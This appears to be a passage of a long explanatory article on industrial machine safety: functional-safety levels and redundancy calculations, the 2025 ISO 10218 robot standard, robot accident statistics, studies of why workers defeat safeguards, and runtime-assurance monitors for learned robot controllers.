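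The limits in OSHA's 2019 request are sensible. When a task is short and the worker can step back quickly, a monitored control with a personal lock may well be safer than a lockout procedure that people skip. A mechanic deep inside a machine has no time to get out if a relay fails, so the disconnect switch should be locked open.

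## How does an engineer show that a safeguard will work?

OSHA let Nucor Steel use safety relays in place of a locked disconnect switch only after examining what would happen if a relay failed. The same question applies to light curtains, interlocked doors and monitored stops, because they also work through a control system. Functional safety is the part of machine safety that deals with such failures. Engineers cannot show that a control system will never fail, but they can show that worn or broken parts will rarely cause a dangerous failure, and they can follow working methods that catch most design errors before the machine runs.

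The main standard for machinery is ISO 13849-1. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains the 2015 edition. The current edition (ISO, 2023) keeps the same basic scheme of levels and categories.

### Naming the function and setting its level

Suppose the robot that loads the press stands behind a fence, and workers open a door in the fence twice a shift to clear jammed sheets. The engineer first writes down the safety function in enough detail to test it. For example, when the door opens in automatic mode, the robot and the press must stop within half a second, and neither may restart until the door is closed and somebody outside has pressed reset. "The door stops the robot" would be too vague. Hauke and colleagues' template also covers how often people will use the function,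 what happens if the power fails, and which function has priority if two respond at once. An omission at this stage is hard to catch later, because the designer and the tester both work from this specification.

The engineer then sets the required performance level from the severity, exposure and avoidance ratings in the risk assessment. A robot arm can kill, a fast one leaves little chance of escape, and the workers go in rarely and briefly. The German industry association ZVEI (2022), in its guide *Safety of machinery*, counts exposure as low if workers go in no more than once every 15 minutes and stay for no more than a twentieth of the operating time. These ratings lead to level d. If the workers had to go in every five minutes, the function would need level e. If they still went in rarely but the arm could not exceed 250 millimetres per second, they could probably step aside, and level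 c would be enough.

Each level corresponds to a range of average rates of dangerous failure, meaning failures that stop the safety function from working:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Per million hours | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 100 | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 to 1 | 2 |
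| e | below 10⁻⁷ | below 0.1 | 3 |

If a thousand machines each had one function at level d and ran 4,000 hours a year, they would together have fewer than four dangerous failures a year on average.

The last column comes from a parallel family of standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in every industry, and IEC 62061 applies its approach to machinery. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The scale also includes SIL 4, for higher risks than machinery usually presents. According to Hauke and colleagues, the methods in IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1 differ but can achieve a comparable reduction in risk. The standards bodies tried to merge the two standards and gave up in 2015. In a survey they carried out for the merger, 90 percent of the 715 respondents used ISO 13849-1.

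The level applies to the whole function, from the door switch to the contactors that cut the power, and the failure rates of the parts add up. If the switch, the controller and the contactors each fail dangerously 0.4 times in a million hours, each reaches level d. Their combined rate is 1.2 dangerous failures in a million hours, so the function reaches only level c.

### What happens after the first fault

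A low failure rate is not enough for the higher levels. ISO 13849-1 also sorts circuits into five categories according to how they behave once something has failed:

| Category | Design | After one dangerous fault | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable parts | The function may be lost | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | The same, but the fault is less likely | c |
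| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | The function may be lost until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels, with some faults detected | The function still works | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels, with nearly all faults detected | The function still works, even if undetected faults accumulate | e |

A channel is a complete chain of components that can carry out the safety function by itself. In the simplest circuit for the door, it consists of one switch, one controller and one contactor. If the contactor's contacts weld together, opening the door no longer stops the robot, and the fault may go unnoticed until a worker has walked in. Well-tried components make such a failure less likely, but complex electronics such as microprocessors generally do not qualify as well-tried.

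Automatic tests can find the fault earlier if they are frequent enough. For category 2, the rule of thumb is 100 tests for each time somebody needs the function. With two door openings in an eight-hour shift, that means testing every two and a half minutes. An electronic circuit can test itself that often without disturbing production, but testing a contactor interrupts the power to the motors. The system can instead test when the door opens, if it can detect the fault and stop the robot before the worker reaches it. It then needs a second way of cutting the power, because a welded contactor cannot do so.

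A category 3 circuit for the door would typically have two switches, two processors and two contactors in series, so that either channel can stop the robot. Each contactor has an auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that shows whether they have opened. If one contactor has not opened, the other still cuts the power, and the controller keeps the robot from restarting.

This check works only when the contactors are supposed to open. If nobody opens the door for a year, one contactor may have been welded shut for most of that time, leaving the robot without redundancy and nobody aware of it. Hauke and colleagues cite a requirement to test such contacts, by hand or automatically, at least once a month for level e and at least once a year for level d in category 3. Faults can also go undetected when the switches of several doors are connected in series, because what happens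 at one door can mask a fault at another. The designer then has to assume that the diagnostics will catch fewer faults.

Engineers measure the quality of these checks by diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect. Under ISO 13849-1, coverage of 60 percent is low, 90 percent is medium and 99 percent is high. If a channel fails dangerously ten times in a million hours, checks with 90 percent coverage miss one of those failures.

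### How much does a second channel help?

Take that remaining rate, λ = 0.000001 per hour, and suppose somebody tests the channel thoroughly once a year, so that the interval *T* is 8,760 hours. The probability that the channel fails during the year is then about λ*T*, or 0.00876. A failure can happen at any time during the year, so on average half a year passes before the test reveals it. The share of time in which the channel would not work if somebody needed it, its unavailability *U*, is therefore:

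U = λT / 2 = 0.00438, or about 0.44 percent

This is about 38 hours a year. With two channels, the function is lost only while both have failed. At a time *t* after the last test, each channel has failed with a probability of about λ*t*, so if they fail independently, the probability that both have failed is (λ*t*)². Unavailability is the average of this probability over the test interval, as Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define it. The average of *t*² from zero to *T* is *T*²/3, which gives:

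U = (λT)² / 3 = 0.0000256, or about 0.0026 percent

The second channel has reduced the unavailability from 38 hours to 13 minutes a year, a factor of about 170. But two channels in the same cabinet share the same heat, dust and power supply. A common-cause failure is one event or condition that disables both. If β is the share of dangerous failures with a common cause, a formula from the safety consultancy exida treats that share as if there were only one channel:

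U = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

With β at 5 percent, the second term is 0.05 × 0.00438 = 0.000219, or about 0.022 percent, which is more than nine times the first.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Unavailability | Time per year | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0026% | 13 minutes | 171 times |
| 2% | 0.011% | 1 hour | 39 times |
| 5% | 0.024% | 2.1 hours | 18 times |
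| 10% | 0.046% | 4 hours | 10 times |

A third identical channel would almost eliminate the first term, but the unavailability at 5 percent would only fall from 0.024 to 0.022 percent, because the common cause would disable that channel too. Testing monthly instead of yearly would reduce the shared term to a twelfth. Removing the shared causes is usually better still.

With a β of 10 percent, two channels in this example would still be about ten times as good as one, but 18 times worse than calculated for independent channels. Hauke and colleagues write that such a β almost completely wipes out the benefit of redundancy, which is too strong for this case.

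ISO 13849-1 does not cover functions that people need only rarely, so it grades functions by failures per hour instead of unavailability. The single channel fails once in a million hours, exactly on the boundary between levels c and d. The two channels with a β of 5 percent lose the function about 0.058 times in a million hours, which is within level e. Common causes account for 0.05 of those 0.058 losses.

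### Estimating the common-cause share

Nobody can measure β, the share of dangerous failures that have a common cause, on a new machine, and Hauke and colleagues say that without a detailed analysis it is at best an estimate. ISO 13849-1 instead has a checklist of eight measures against such failures, worth up to 100 points in total. A circuit in category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65 points, and engineers can then assume a β of 2 percent in the simplified calculation.

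Protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference earns the most points, 25. Building the channels with different technologies or designs earns 20, and separating their signal paths earns 15. A designer who skips the last two but does everything else on the list gets exactly 65 points. The 2 percent is therefore more a convention than a finding, since two identical channels with their cables side by side can pass.

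The right measure also depends on how the common cause acts. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish a shock, which disables the channels at once, from a stress such as heat, humidity or vibration, which disables them over a period. If vibration loosens a terminal in one channel in March and in the other in June, a test in April would prevent the loss of the function. More frequent testing can't prevent a voltage surge from destroying both channels at once, so the designer has to protect the circuit against surges.

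### Faults without a failure rate

All these figures describe random hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out or a transistor breaking down. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but its manufacturer can estimate the average failure rate, and the designer adds up the rates of the parts. Where the data do not distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones, Hauke and colleagues recommend assuming that half are dangerous.

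A systematic fault is built in, and removing it requires changing the design, the manufacturing, the documentation or the way people use the machine. For example, a programmer may have confused two doors, or the specification may have omitted setup mode. The fault causes a failure every time particular conditions occur and never otherwise, so it has no meaningful rate per hour. All software faults are systematic because software does not wear out.

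A second channel doesn't protect against a fault it shares with the first. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two ordinary industrial controllers in a two-channel circuit. An overvoltage in their power supply can disable both, even if they come from different makers. If both run the same program, an error in it affects both at the same moment. In the institute's experience, using different programs or technologies is a major benefit. But two teams that work from the same faulty specification will probably both build the fault in.

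Engineers therefore deal with systematic faults through their development process. For software, they follow the V model. They work down one side of the V by writing a specification, dividing the system into modules and writing the code. They work up the other side by testing each module, then the modules together, and finally the whole program against the specification. Hauke and colleagues advise having somebody outside the project check the specification. Engineers also document every version, because a later change, perhaps by someone who never met the original designer, can introduce a new fault. These measures are stricter when the required performance level is higher.

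Some precautions work while the machine is running. A hydraulic valve that stays in one position for a long time can stick because fine dirt settles in its gap. The designer can give it a stronger return spring and have the control system move it regularly, for example at least every eight hours.

The failure rate for level e is calculated for the hardware, while the case for the software rests on the quality of the development work. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that even the best figures do not help if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. A performance level is good evidence that parts will not fail too often and that the engineers worked carefully, but it is not a measured probability that the safeguard will work. It is even harder to interpret for a component that learned its behaviour from data.

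### Verification and validation

Once the design is far enough along, the engineer verifies it by comparing the level it achieves with the level it needs. If the design falls short, better parts or diagnostics may be enough, or the circuit may need a second channel. The engineer then validates the finished function by checking whether it meets every requirement in the specification, including the half-second stop and the reset.

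The validation team first analyzes the circuit and its possible faults, then tests whatever the analysis cannot settle. For the door, a tester might disconnect one switch, bridge the wires of the other, or hold a contactor closed, and check each time that the robot still stops and will not restart.

Designers could list possible faults indefinitely, so the standard limits which ones they must consider. They may exclude a fault if it is technically very improbable, such as a short circuit between well-separated conductors, but they have to give their reasons. They may also ignore the possibility of two independent faults occurring at the same moment, which is reasonable when faults come from wear but not when somebody could cause both on purpose.

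### Why the safety controller is separate

The robot's task controller plans paths, operates the gripper and communicates with the press. Its program is usually much larger than the safety program, and people change it whenever the product changes. If the same program also monitored the door, the engineer would have to check after every change that opening the door still stopped the robot. A separate safety controller can stay small and unchanged, and it keeps working if the task program crashes.

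The most thorough way to separate the safety program from the task program is to run them on two controllers with separate programming software. To save money, many manufacturers prefer to write both programs with the same software. Hauke and colleagues accept this provided that the task program never overwrites any variable or output of the safety program and safety signals always have priority.

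They also forbid linking the two with a logical OR. If the robot may move when the door is closed OR the task controller commands it to move, a fault in the task controller could start the robot with the door open. With AND, the robot moves only if both conditions hold, so the task controller can stop the robot but cannot start it while the door is open. Anything the controllers share weakens their separation. For example, a common power supply can still disable both.

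The safety controller's settings also need protection. They include the maximum speed, the boundaries of the restricted space and the size of the tool. One extra zero could change a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second to 2,500, and a correct program would then enforce the wrong limit. Hauke and colleagues want the specification to include measures against tampering, such as key switches and access codes, and ISO's 2025 robot standard has a separate clause on setting these parameters.

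The integrator also records the checksum of the settings with the test results. If the employer later finds a different checksum, the old test results no longer apply. With a 32-bit checksum, a random change has about one chance in four billion of producing the same checksum. The checksum does not show that the original settings were right, and it offers little protection against a person who can change both the settings and the record.

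### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

The 2011 edition of the robot standard required performance level d with category 3 for nearly all safety functions of all industrial robots. It named only a few functions, while part 1 of the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025). Careful readers could already infer many of the requirements from the old text, but manufacturers could interpret them in different ways. Nelson Shea, who led the revision and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, expects every robot manufacturer to have gaps to close.

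Part 2 now lists the safety functions of a robot installation and marks each as mandatory, conditional or optional. Each has an intended result and a default level, which is d for both the enabling device and the reduced speed limit. According to IBF Solutions, a designer may choose a different level only after a more comprehensive risk assessment. Designers also have more freedom in how they reach level d. Ferraro and colleagues report that a single channel with tests can replace the two channels of category 3 if the function has fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours, less than half the rate that level d allows.

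The new edition also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second, and cannot press with more than 50 newtons. These must be physical limits of the arm that don't depend on any safety function. Every other robot is in Class II. Because a Class I arm can do little harm even if its controls fail, its safety functions normally need only level b, which a single channel can reach without tests.

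This makes small robots cheaper to build but can leave the integrator unable to claim the level that a tool requires. Ferraro and colleagues consider a protective stop that has to halt both a Class I arm at level b and a gripper at level c. Without exact failure rates, the integrator can claim at most level b for the combined function, although a dangerous tool may require d. The integrator can sometimes give the gripper a separate safety function, such as one that keeps it from dropping its load. Otherwise somebody has to improve the arm's circuit. The class makes sense because weaker machines need less reliable controls, but it describes only the bare arm.

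ISO added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. It also moved most of ISO/TS 15066, including the separation formula and the contact limits, into part 2 of the standard. The additions lengthened part 1 from 50 to 95 pages and part 2 from 72 to 223, according to ANSI.

ISO 10218 gained legal recognition in Europe in September 2026, but that recognition may not last long. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), the list that includes the standard expires on 20 January 2027, together with the old Machinery Directive. The standard will presumably need a new listing under the Machinery Regulation.

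The US adoption is complete. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry body, published parts 1 and 2 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 in September 2025 (A3, 2025). They contain the full text of both ISO parts and replace the 2012 edition. In January 2026, A3 announced part 3, which American experts developed for companies that use robots (A3, 2026). R15.06 remains guidance for US employers, not law.

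## Who still gets hurt, and why do people disable safeguards?

A performance level indicates how rarely the parts of a safeguard should fail. It doesn't cover a gap in the fence, or an operator who unscrews a door switch because the door slows the job. In American records, more than half of robot-related deaths happened during maintenance, often in small jobs such as clearing a jam. German safety experts say that clearing faults is also the most common reason factory workers disable safeguards.

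### Deaths and severe injuries

American accident statistics have had no separate code for robots. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) therefore searched the written descriptions in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles this census from death certificates, news reports and government files. Layne searched for terms including "robot", "laser guided" and "driverless", read each match to check that a robot was involved, and counted 41 deaths in 26 years.

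In 32 of the 41 deaths (78 percent), the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and most of the deaths occurred in manufacturing. At least 24 happened during maintenance. Of the 17 maintenance deaths with a described task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

Layne believes the true number of deaths is probably higher, because the search missed accidents described with other words, such as "manipulator". The share of deaths during maintenance is also a minimum. It rose from 42 percent in the first 13 years to 73 percent in the next 13, but the descriptions also became more detailed over that time.

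The count doesn't account for exposure, meaning how many robots there were and how long people spent near them. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, while American deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first half of the period and 22 in the second. If American factories added robots at anything like the worldwide rate, deaths per robot fell considerably, but we can't confirm this from Layne's figures.

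We also cannot tell from these death counts how much more dangerous maintenance is than other work without knowing how many hours people spent on each. If maintenance made up a tenth of the hours people spent near robots, the 24 deaths during maintenance and 17 at other times would make maintenance about 13 times as deadly per hour as other work. If it made up half, maintenance would be only 1.4 times as deadly.

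*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA received from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The paper recommends guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. A scanner that only detects people walking up to a robot would miss an operator who is already standing there and puts a finger into the gripper.

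### What was missing

According to Layne, the first robot-related death in the United States occurred at a car factory in 1979. A robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for half an hour. Evidently no safeguard stopped the arm when the worker came within its reach or after it hit them.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the "safety pole" accident of July 1984, which it calls the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States. A robot at a die-casting plant took castings out of a machine, cooled them and put them into a press. Rails with an interlocked gate separated it from the workers, but left openings of 81 and 48 centimetres between the rails and the machines on either side. The interlock could stop the robot only if somebody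 opened the gate.

An operator with 15 years' experience entered the robot's work area, either through an opening or past the rails. He was carrying an air hose and may have wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post meant to stop the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A worker at the next machine heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The operator died five days later.

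Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the main cause may have been the operator's behaviour. He had completed the robot manufacturer's training course three weeks earlier, and both the course and his colleagues had warned him not to go in while the robot was running. But scrap was collecting beside the robot, and the plant had left a way to walk in and reach it. After the accident, the company replaced the rails with a fence that covered the openings. This was probably more useful than another warning would have been.

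Sanderson and colleagues compare this case with four deaths in Japan. One of the Japanese workers had climbed over a safety fence, and another had climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. In all five cases, an experienced worker went in to fix a problem, and the robot struck the worker from behind and pushed them against other equipment. Five cases are too few to generalise from, but they fit the pattern in Layne's count.

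In the reflector-cleaning accident, the worker did not disable a safeguard. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider lockout among the possible causes. Servicing in automatic mode would have been acceptable only with a safeguard that stopped the robot and kept it from restarting.

A driverless forklift killed a warehouse worker in a similar way in 2015, as Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*. The forklift had stopped because its sensors detected an obstacle, probably a piece of plastic stuck to the forks. Investigators believe the worker bent down under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, to pull the plastic off. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work and lowered its forks. The manufacturer had instructed users to trigger the emergency stop before removing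 an obstacle.

In both accidents, only a fault was keeping the machine still, so correcting the fault started it. A manual reset would have prevented this.

### How often people defeat safeguards

The operator in the die-casting plant got past a safeguard that was still working. Other workers defeat safeguards, meaning they deliberately disable or bypass them. A common target is the door switch. On many machines, closing the door pushes a metal key on the door, called an actuator, into a switch on the frame. If somebody unscrews the actuator and leaves it in the switch, the controller receives the closed-door signal even when the door is open. Apfeld's *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* describes one case in which somebody had attached a chain to the actuator to make it easier to pull out again. Apfeld also reports that accident investigators have found dirty, corroded machines with brand-new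 door switches.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) summarises a German study of how often safeguards are defeated in metalworking. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 safety experts, and inspectors investigated about 200 machines with defeated safeguards. In the 940 questionnaires analysed, the average estimate was that 37 percent of safeguards were defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) breaks this down into 14 percent defeated permanently and 23 percent temporarily.

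A DGUV press release describes the 37 percent as a share of machines instead, which is probably wrong because respondents were asked about safeguards. If every machine in a factory has four safeguards and one of the four is defeated on each, that is 25 percent of safeguards but 100 percent of machines. The 37 percent is also an average of opinions rather than a count. Safety professionals who worked in the factories gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

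The full report, now on DGUV's website, details 202 cases that inspectors found on visits or heard about from staff. These probably include too many obvious cases, such as a bypassed door switch, and too few that are hard to see, such as a software change. Defeating the safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and in roughly three quarters of the cases nobody had to make or buy a tool or key. Most of the machines were less than ten years old. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to defeat the safeguard.

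People often defeated a safeguard for one task, such as setting up the machine. In 69 percent of such cases, the safeguard was still defeated when the machine went back to automatic production. About 5 percent of operators did not know they were working on a machine with a defeated safeguard.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a newer survey, from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2 percent of machines, temporarily on 17.2 percent and permanently on 10 percent. When asked which tasks people most often defeat safeguards for, 63.3 percent named troubleshooting and fault clearance, and about half each named machine setup and repairs.

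The fall from 37 to 27.2 percent does not show that defeating safeguards has become less common, because the first figure is for safeguards in metalworking and the second is for machines in all industries. In wood and metal processing, the new estimate was 39.6 percent of machines. Most respondents believed that defeating had become less common over the previous ten years, but this is also an opinion.

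Half of the respondents (50.7 percent) said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company or in one they supervised. Only 16.9 percent could say that this had never happened. DGUV compared companies where superiors tolerate defeating, at least in some circumstances, with companies where they do not:

| | Tolerated | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
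| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents who knew of an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Tolerance plausibly leads to more defeating of safeguards, and more defeating to more accidents, but the survey's design may explain part of the difference. Each respondent both estimated how common defeating was and answered the questions about superiors and accidents. Some respondents supervised several companies, which gave them more chances to encounter both a tolerant superior and an accident. DGUV also recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so respondents may have been unusually concerned about the subject.

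According to the 2006 report, German accident statistics did not record whether somebody had defeated a safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French news report on the newer survey, puts injuries from defeated safeguards at about 10,000 a year, but without such records this can only be a rough estimate.

### People defeat what blocks the task

In the 2006 study, respondents most often said that people defeat safeguards to work faster (353 people), for convenience (238), or because of pressure of time or performance (226). Far fewer mentioned ignorance or underestimation of the danger. When inspectors asked operators of machines with defeated safeguards what they gained, about a quarter said faster work or higher output, and more than 9 percent said they could not do the job otherwise.

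Suppose an operator has to open a locked door 40 times a shift and waits 30 seconds each time for the bolt to withdraw. That is 20 minutes of waiting per shift. If defeating the lock takes 12 minutes, the operator recovers that time after 24 openings, before the first shift ends.

In other cases, people disable safeguards to see the work. A metal-cutting machine usually has an enclosure to contain chips and coolant. During setup, the operator may have to watch from close by as the tool approaches the workpiece. If the machine has no mode that allows slow movement with the door open, the operator can do this only by making the controller register the door as closed. The machine then runs in automatic mode, possibly at full speed, with the operator leaning in.

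Among machines whose safeguards people had defeated for automatic operation or setting up, about 30 to 40 percent offered no safe way to do the task. People defeated safeguards on the others even though a safe method existed, which Apfeld attributes mainly to poor ergonomics, such as safeguards that restrict the view or slow the work.

DGUV's report explains the behaviour in terms of rewards and punishments. Defeating a safeguard brings an immediate benefit, while accidents are rare and superiors often say nothing. After a thousand uneventful days, an operator concludes that nothing ever happens. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. Inspectors may tend to see danger in a violation because of their profession, but operators cannot easily judge the risk of a rare event from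 their own experience. 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents had occurred on the 202 machines, though the defeated safeguard did not cause all of them.

If this account is right, the safeguards people defeat most often should be the ones that get in their way most. The newer survey gives this some support. About 45 percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, while about 15 percent said the same of protective devices, such as light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV says this is because people find protective devices less of a hindrance. But these devices may also be harder to defeat than a door switch, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

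Operators usually have little say in the decisions that create the incentive to disable safeguards. Apfeld describes a "vicious circle" that begins when a designer adds safeguards to a finished machine. A salesperson may then sell the machine for work it does not suit, and a buyer may choose it because it is cheap. That purchase can commit the factory to defeating safeguards for 20 or 30 years. Apfeld recommends letting the future operator assess the machine before the company buys it.

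Telling operators to obey the rules doesn't help when they cannot do a task with the safeguard in place. Discipline may still help where a safe but slower method exists. In the survey, 72.4 percent of respondents favoured more intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine, and 66.9 percent favoured a clear commitment from management.

### Designing for the incentive

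ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, requires designers to address people's motives for defeating them. An earlier European standard, EN 1088, required interlocks that people could not easily bypass by hand or with everyday objects such as screws, keys and coins. Standards writers later added spare actuators to the bypass methods that designers had to anticipate. The study also influenced the 2013 edition of ISO 14119, which replaced EN 1088.

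*ISO 14119 (2013)*, a page from the interlock maker Fortress Safety, describes a four-step process. The designer first meets the basic requirements for choosing and installing the interlock, then checks whether anybody would have a reason to defeat it. If so, the designer tries to remove that reason, for instance by adding a special operating mode. The designer makes the interlock harder to defeat only if a reason remains.

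The designer can make a door switch harder to defeat by putting it out of reach, fastening the actuator with rivets, or using a coded switch that responds only to its own actuator. The controller can also check whether the signals are consistent. If it has recorded 30 jams in a week but no door openings, somebody has probably defeated the switch. These measures are meant for a worker in a hurry, not for a machine that works against its own safeguards.

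For the second step, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers developed an assessment matrix, which ISO 14119 includes as an informative annex. DGUV's web application *MaSeM* uses the same method. The assessor lists the machine's operating modes, its safeguards, and every task people do in the area each safeguard protects. For each task, the assessor enters and rates the benefits of defeating the safeguard, such as higher output or a better view, and the application uses these ratings to determine the incentive to defeat it.

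A worker's incentive to defeat the interlocked door in the fence around a press-loading robot depends on the task. Clearing a jammed sheet may create little incentive, because the worker wants the robot to stand still anyway. But if the gripper keeps dropping sheets, the worker has to watch it pick one up, perhaps from half a metre away. A working interlock prevents this in automatic mode, so the incentive is high. The designer could install a window or a camera near the gripper, or let the worker run the same movement in manual mode, at low speed and with an enabling device. The assessor would then rate the task again.

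*Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, from the insurers at DGUV, says that machines count as unsafe if they give people a strong incentive to defeat the safeguards, and that companies must not operate such machines. By this standard, the machine is at fault as well as the operator. Apfeld goes further, arguing that a machine should not carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU law, if people will foreseeably defeat its safeguards. About half of the machines in the 2006 study had the mark.

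### Do the tools work?

The matrix can identify reasons to defeat a safeguard, but it cannot predict whether anyone will, because that also depends on stress, supervision and company culture. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah therefore developed a broader tool for machines already in use. It lists 72 possible incentives, from poor visibility to bonuses for fast work. A safety practitioner rates the effect of each one on a given task as none, slight or significant, and a spreadsheet calculates the probability of bypassing.

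*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) describes a trial in four plants in Quebec. Five practitioners applied the tool to 18 machines and 37 activities, and reported that people bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities. The two most common incentives were that bypassing made the work easier and that the task was impossible with the safeguard in place. These results agree well with the German findings.

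*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports a satisfaction score of 82 percent, which sounds better than it is. The researchers asked each plant six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tool was easy to use, and left out two unclear answers. Of the remaining 22 answers listed in the paper, 18 were "yes". One plant did not find the tool useful for identifying incentives to bypass safeguards, and another did not think it was suitable for estimating how likely bypassing was.

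All four plants called the probability levels accurate, but this is weak evidence that the tool can predict bypassing. It gives one of its two highest levels only if the practitioner has already recorded that people are bypassing the safeguard. Otherwise the result is at most "moderate", however strong the incentives are. The tool may still help a plant decide which machine to improve first. To find out whether it prevents bypassing, researchers would have to count bypassed safeguards before and after the improvements, preferably on unannounced visits, because people can quickly restore most bypassed safeguards.

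## What do the rules ask when the machine itself learns?

A conventional robot repeats a path that a programmer wrote. In other robots, a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error chooses the movements. Such a learned controller may pick up a bent sheet that no programmer planned for, but nobody can read through it to find out what it will do next. Engineers usually keep the learned controller out of the safety function and put a simple, tested device between it and the motors. This works for an arm that can safely stand still, but much less well for a humanoid robot that balances on two legs and may fall when somebody cuts its power.

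### Where the usual methods break down

An engineer can require a camera system to detect everybody, but cannot define a person in terms of pixels, so developers train the system on examples. Its specification is therefore less precise than a rule such as "when the door opens, the robot stops within half a second". The trained network may work exactly as they built it and still miss somebody kneeling behind a pallet. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), carmakers have a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, which covers functions that work correctly but are inadequate.

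Like other software, a trained network has no failure rate in the usual sense, because its faults are systematic. Testers can count its errors on a set of images, but the count applies only to similar conditions. A network that misses one person in 10,000 in summer may miss far more in winter, when workers wear dark coats. Its errors also come in runs. If it misses a kneeling worker in one frame, it will probably miss the same worker in the next ten.

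Testing for long enough to make up for this is rarely practical. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). For a system exactly at the limit, this chance falls to 5 percent only after about 3 million hours, or about 340 years of running one robot. A thousand robots could accumulate those hours in about four months, but a retrained network is a new component, so testing starts again unless somebody can show that the old results still apply.

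*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out that functional safety standards have traditionally not addressed these traits of learned software. A newer document for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, shifts the focus from the implementation to the data and development tools. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. For a factory camera, this conversion would mean working out how many missed frames lead to one injury.

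### A simple controller beside a complex one

The Simplex architecture avoids most of these problems because it does not rely on the learned controller for safety. Its inventors wanted to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. In each control cycle:

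1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still keep the machine out of danger after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the safe controller takes over.
4. Once the machine is well clear of danger, the monitor may hand control back.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. If the car is heading for a wall, the instructor has to brake early enough to stop in time, and how early depends on the brakes. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The boundary for switching control to the instructor is therefore at least 40 metres from the wall, plus the distance the car covers while the instructor reacts. Working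 out this boundary is the hard part of the design, and engineers have to redo it for each use.

Such arrangements are called runtime assurance. One example is Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the system's safe controller, a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

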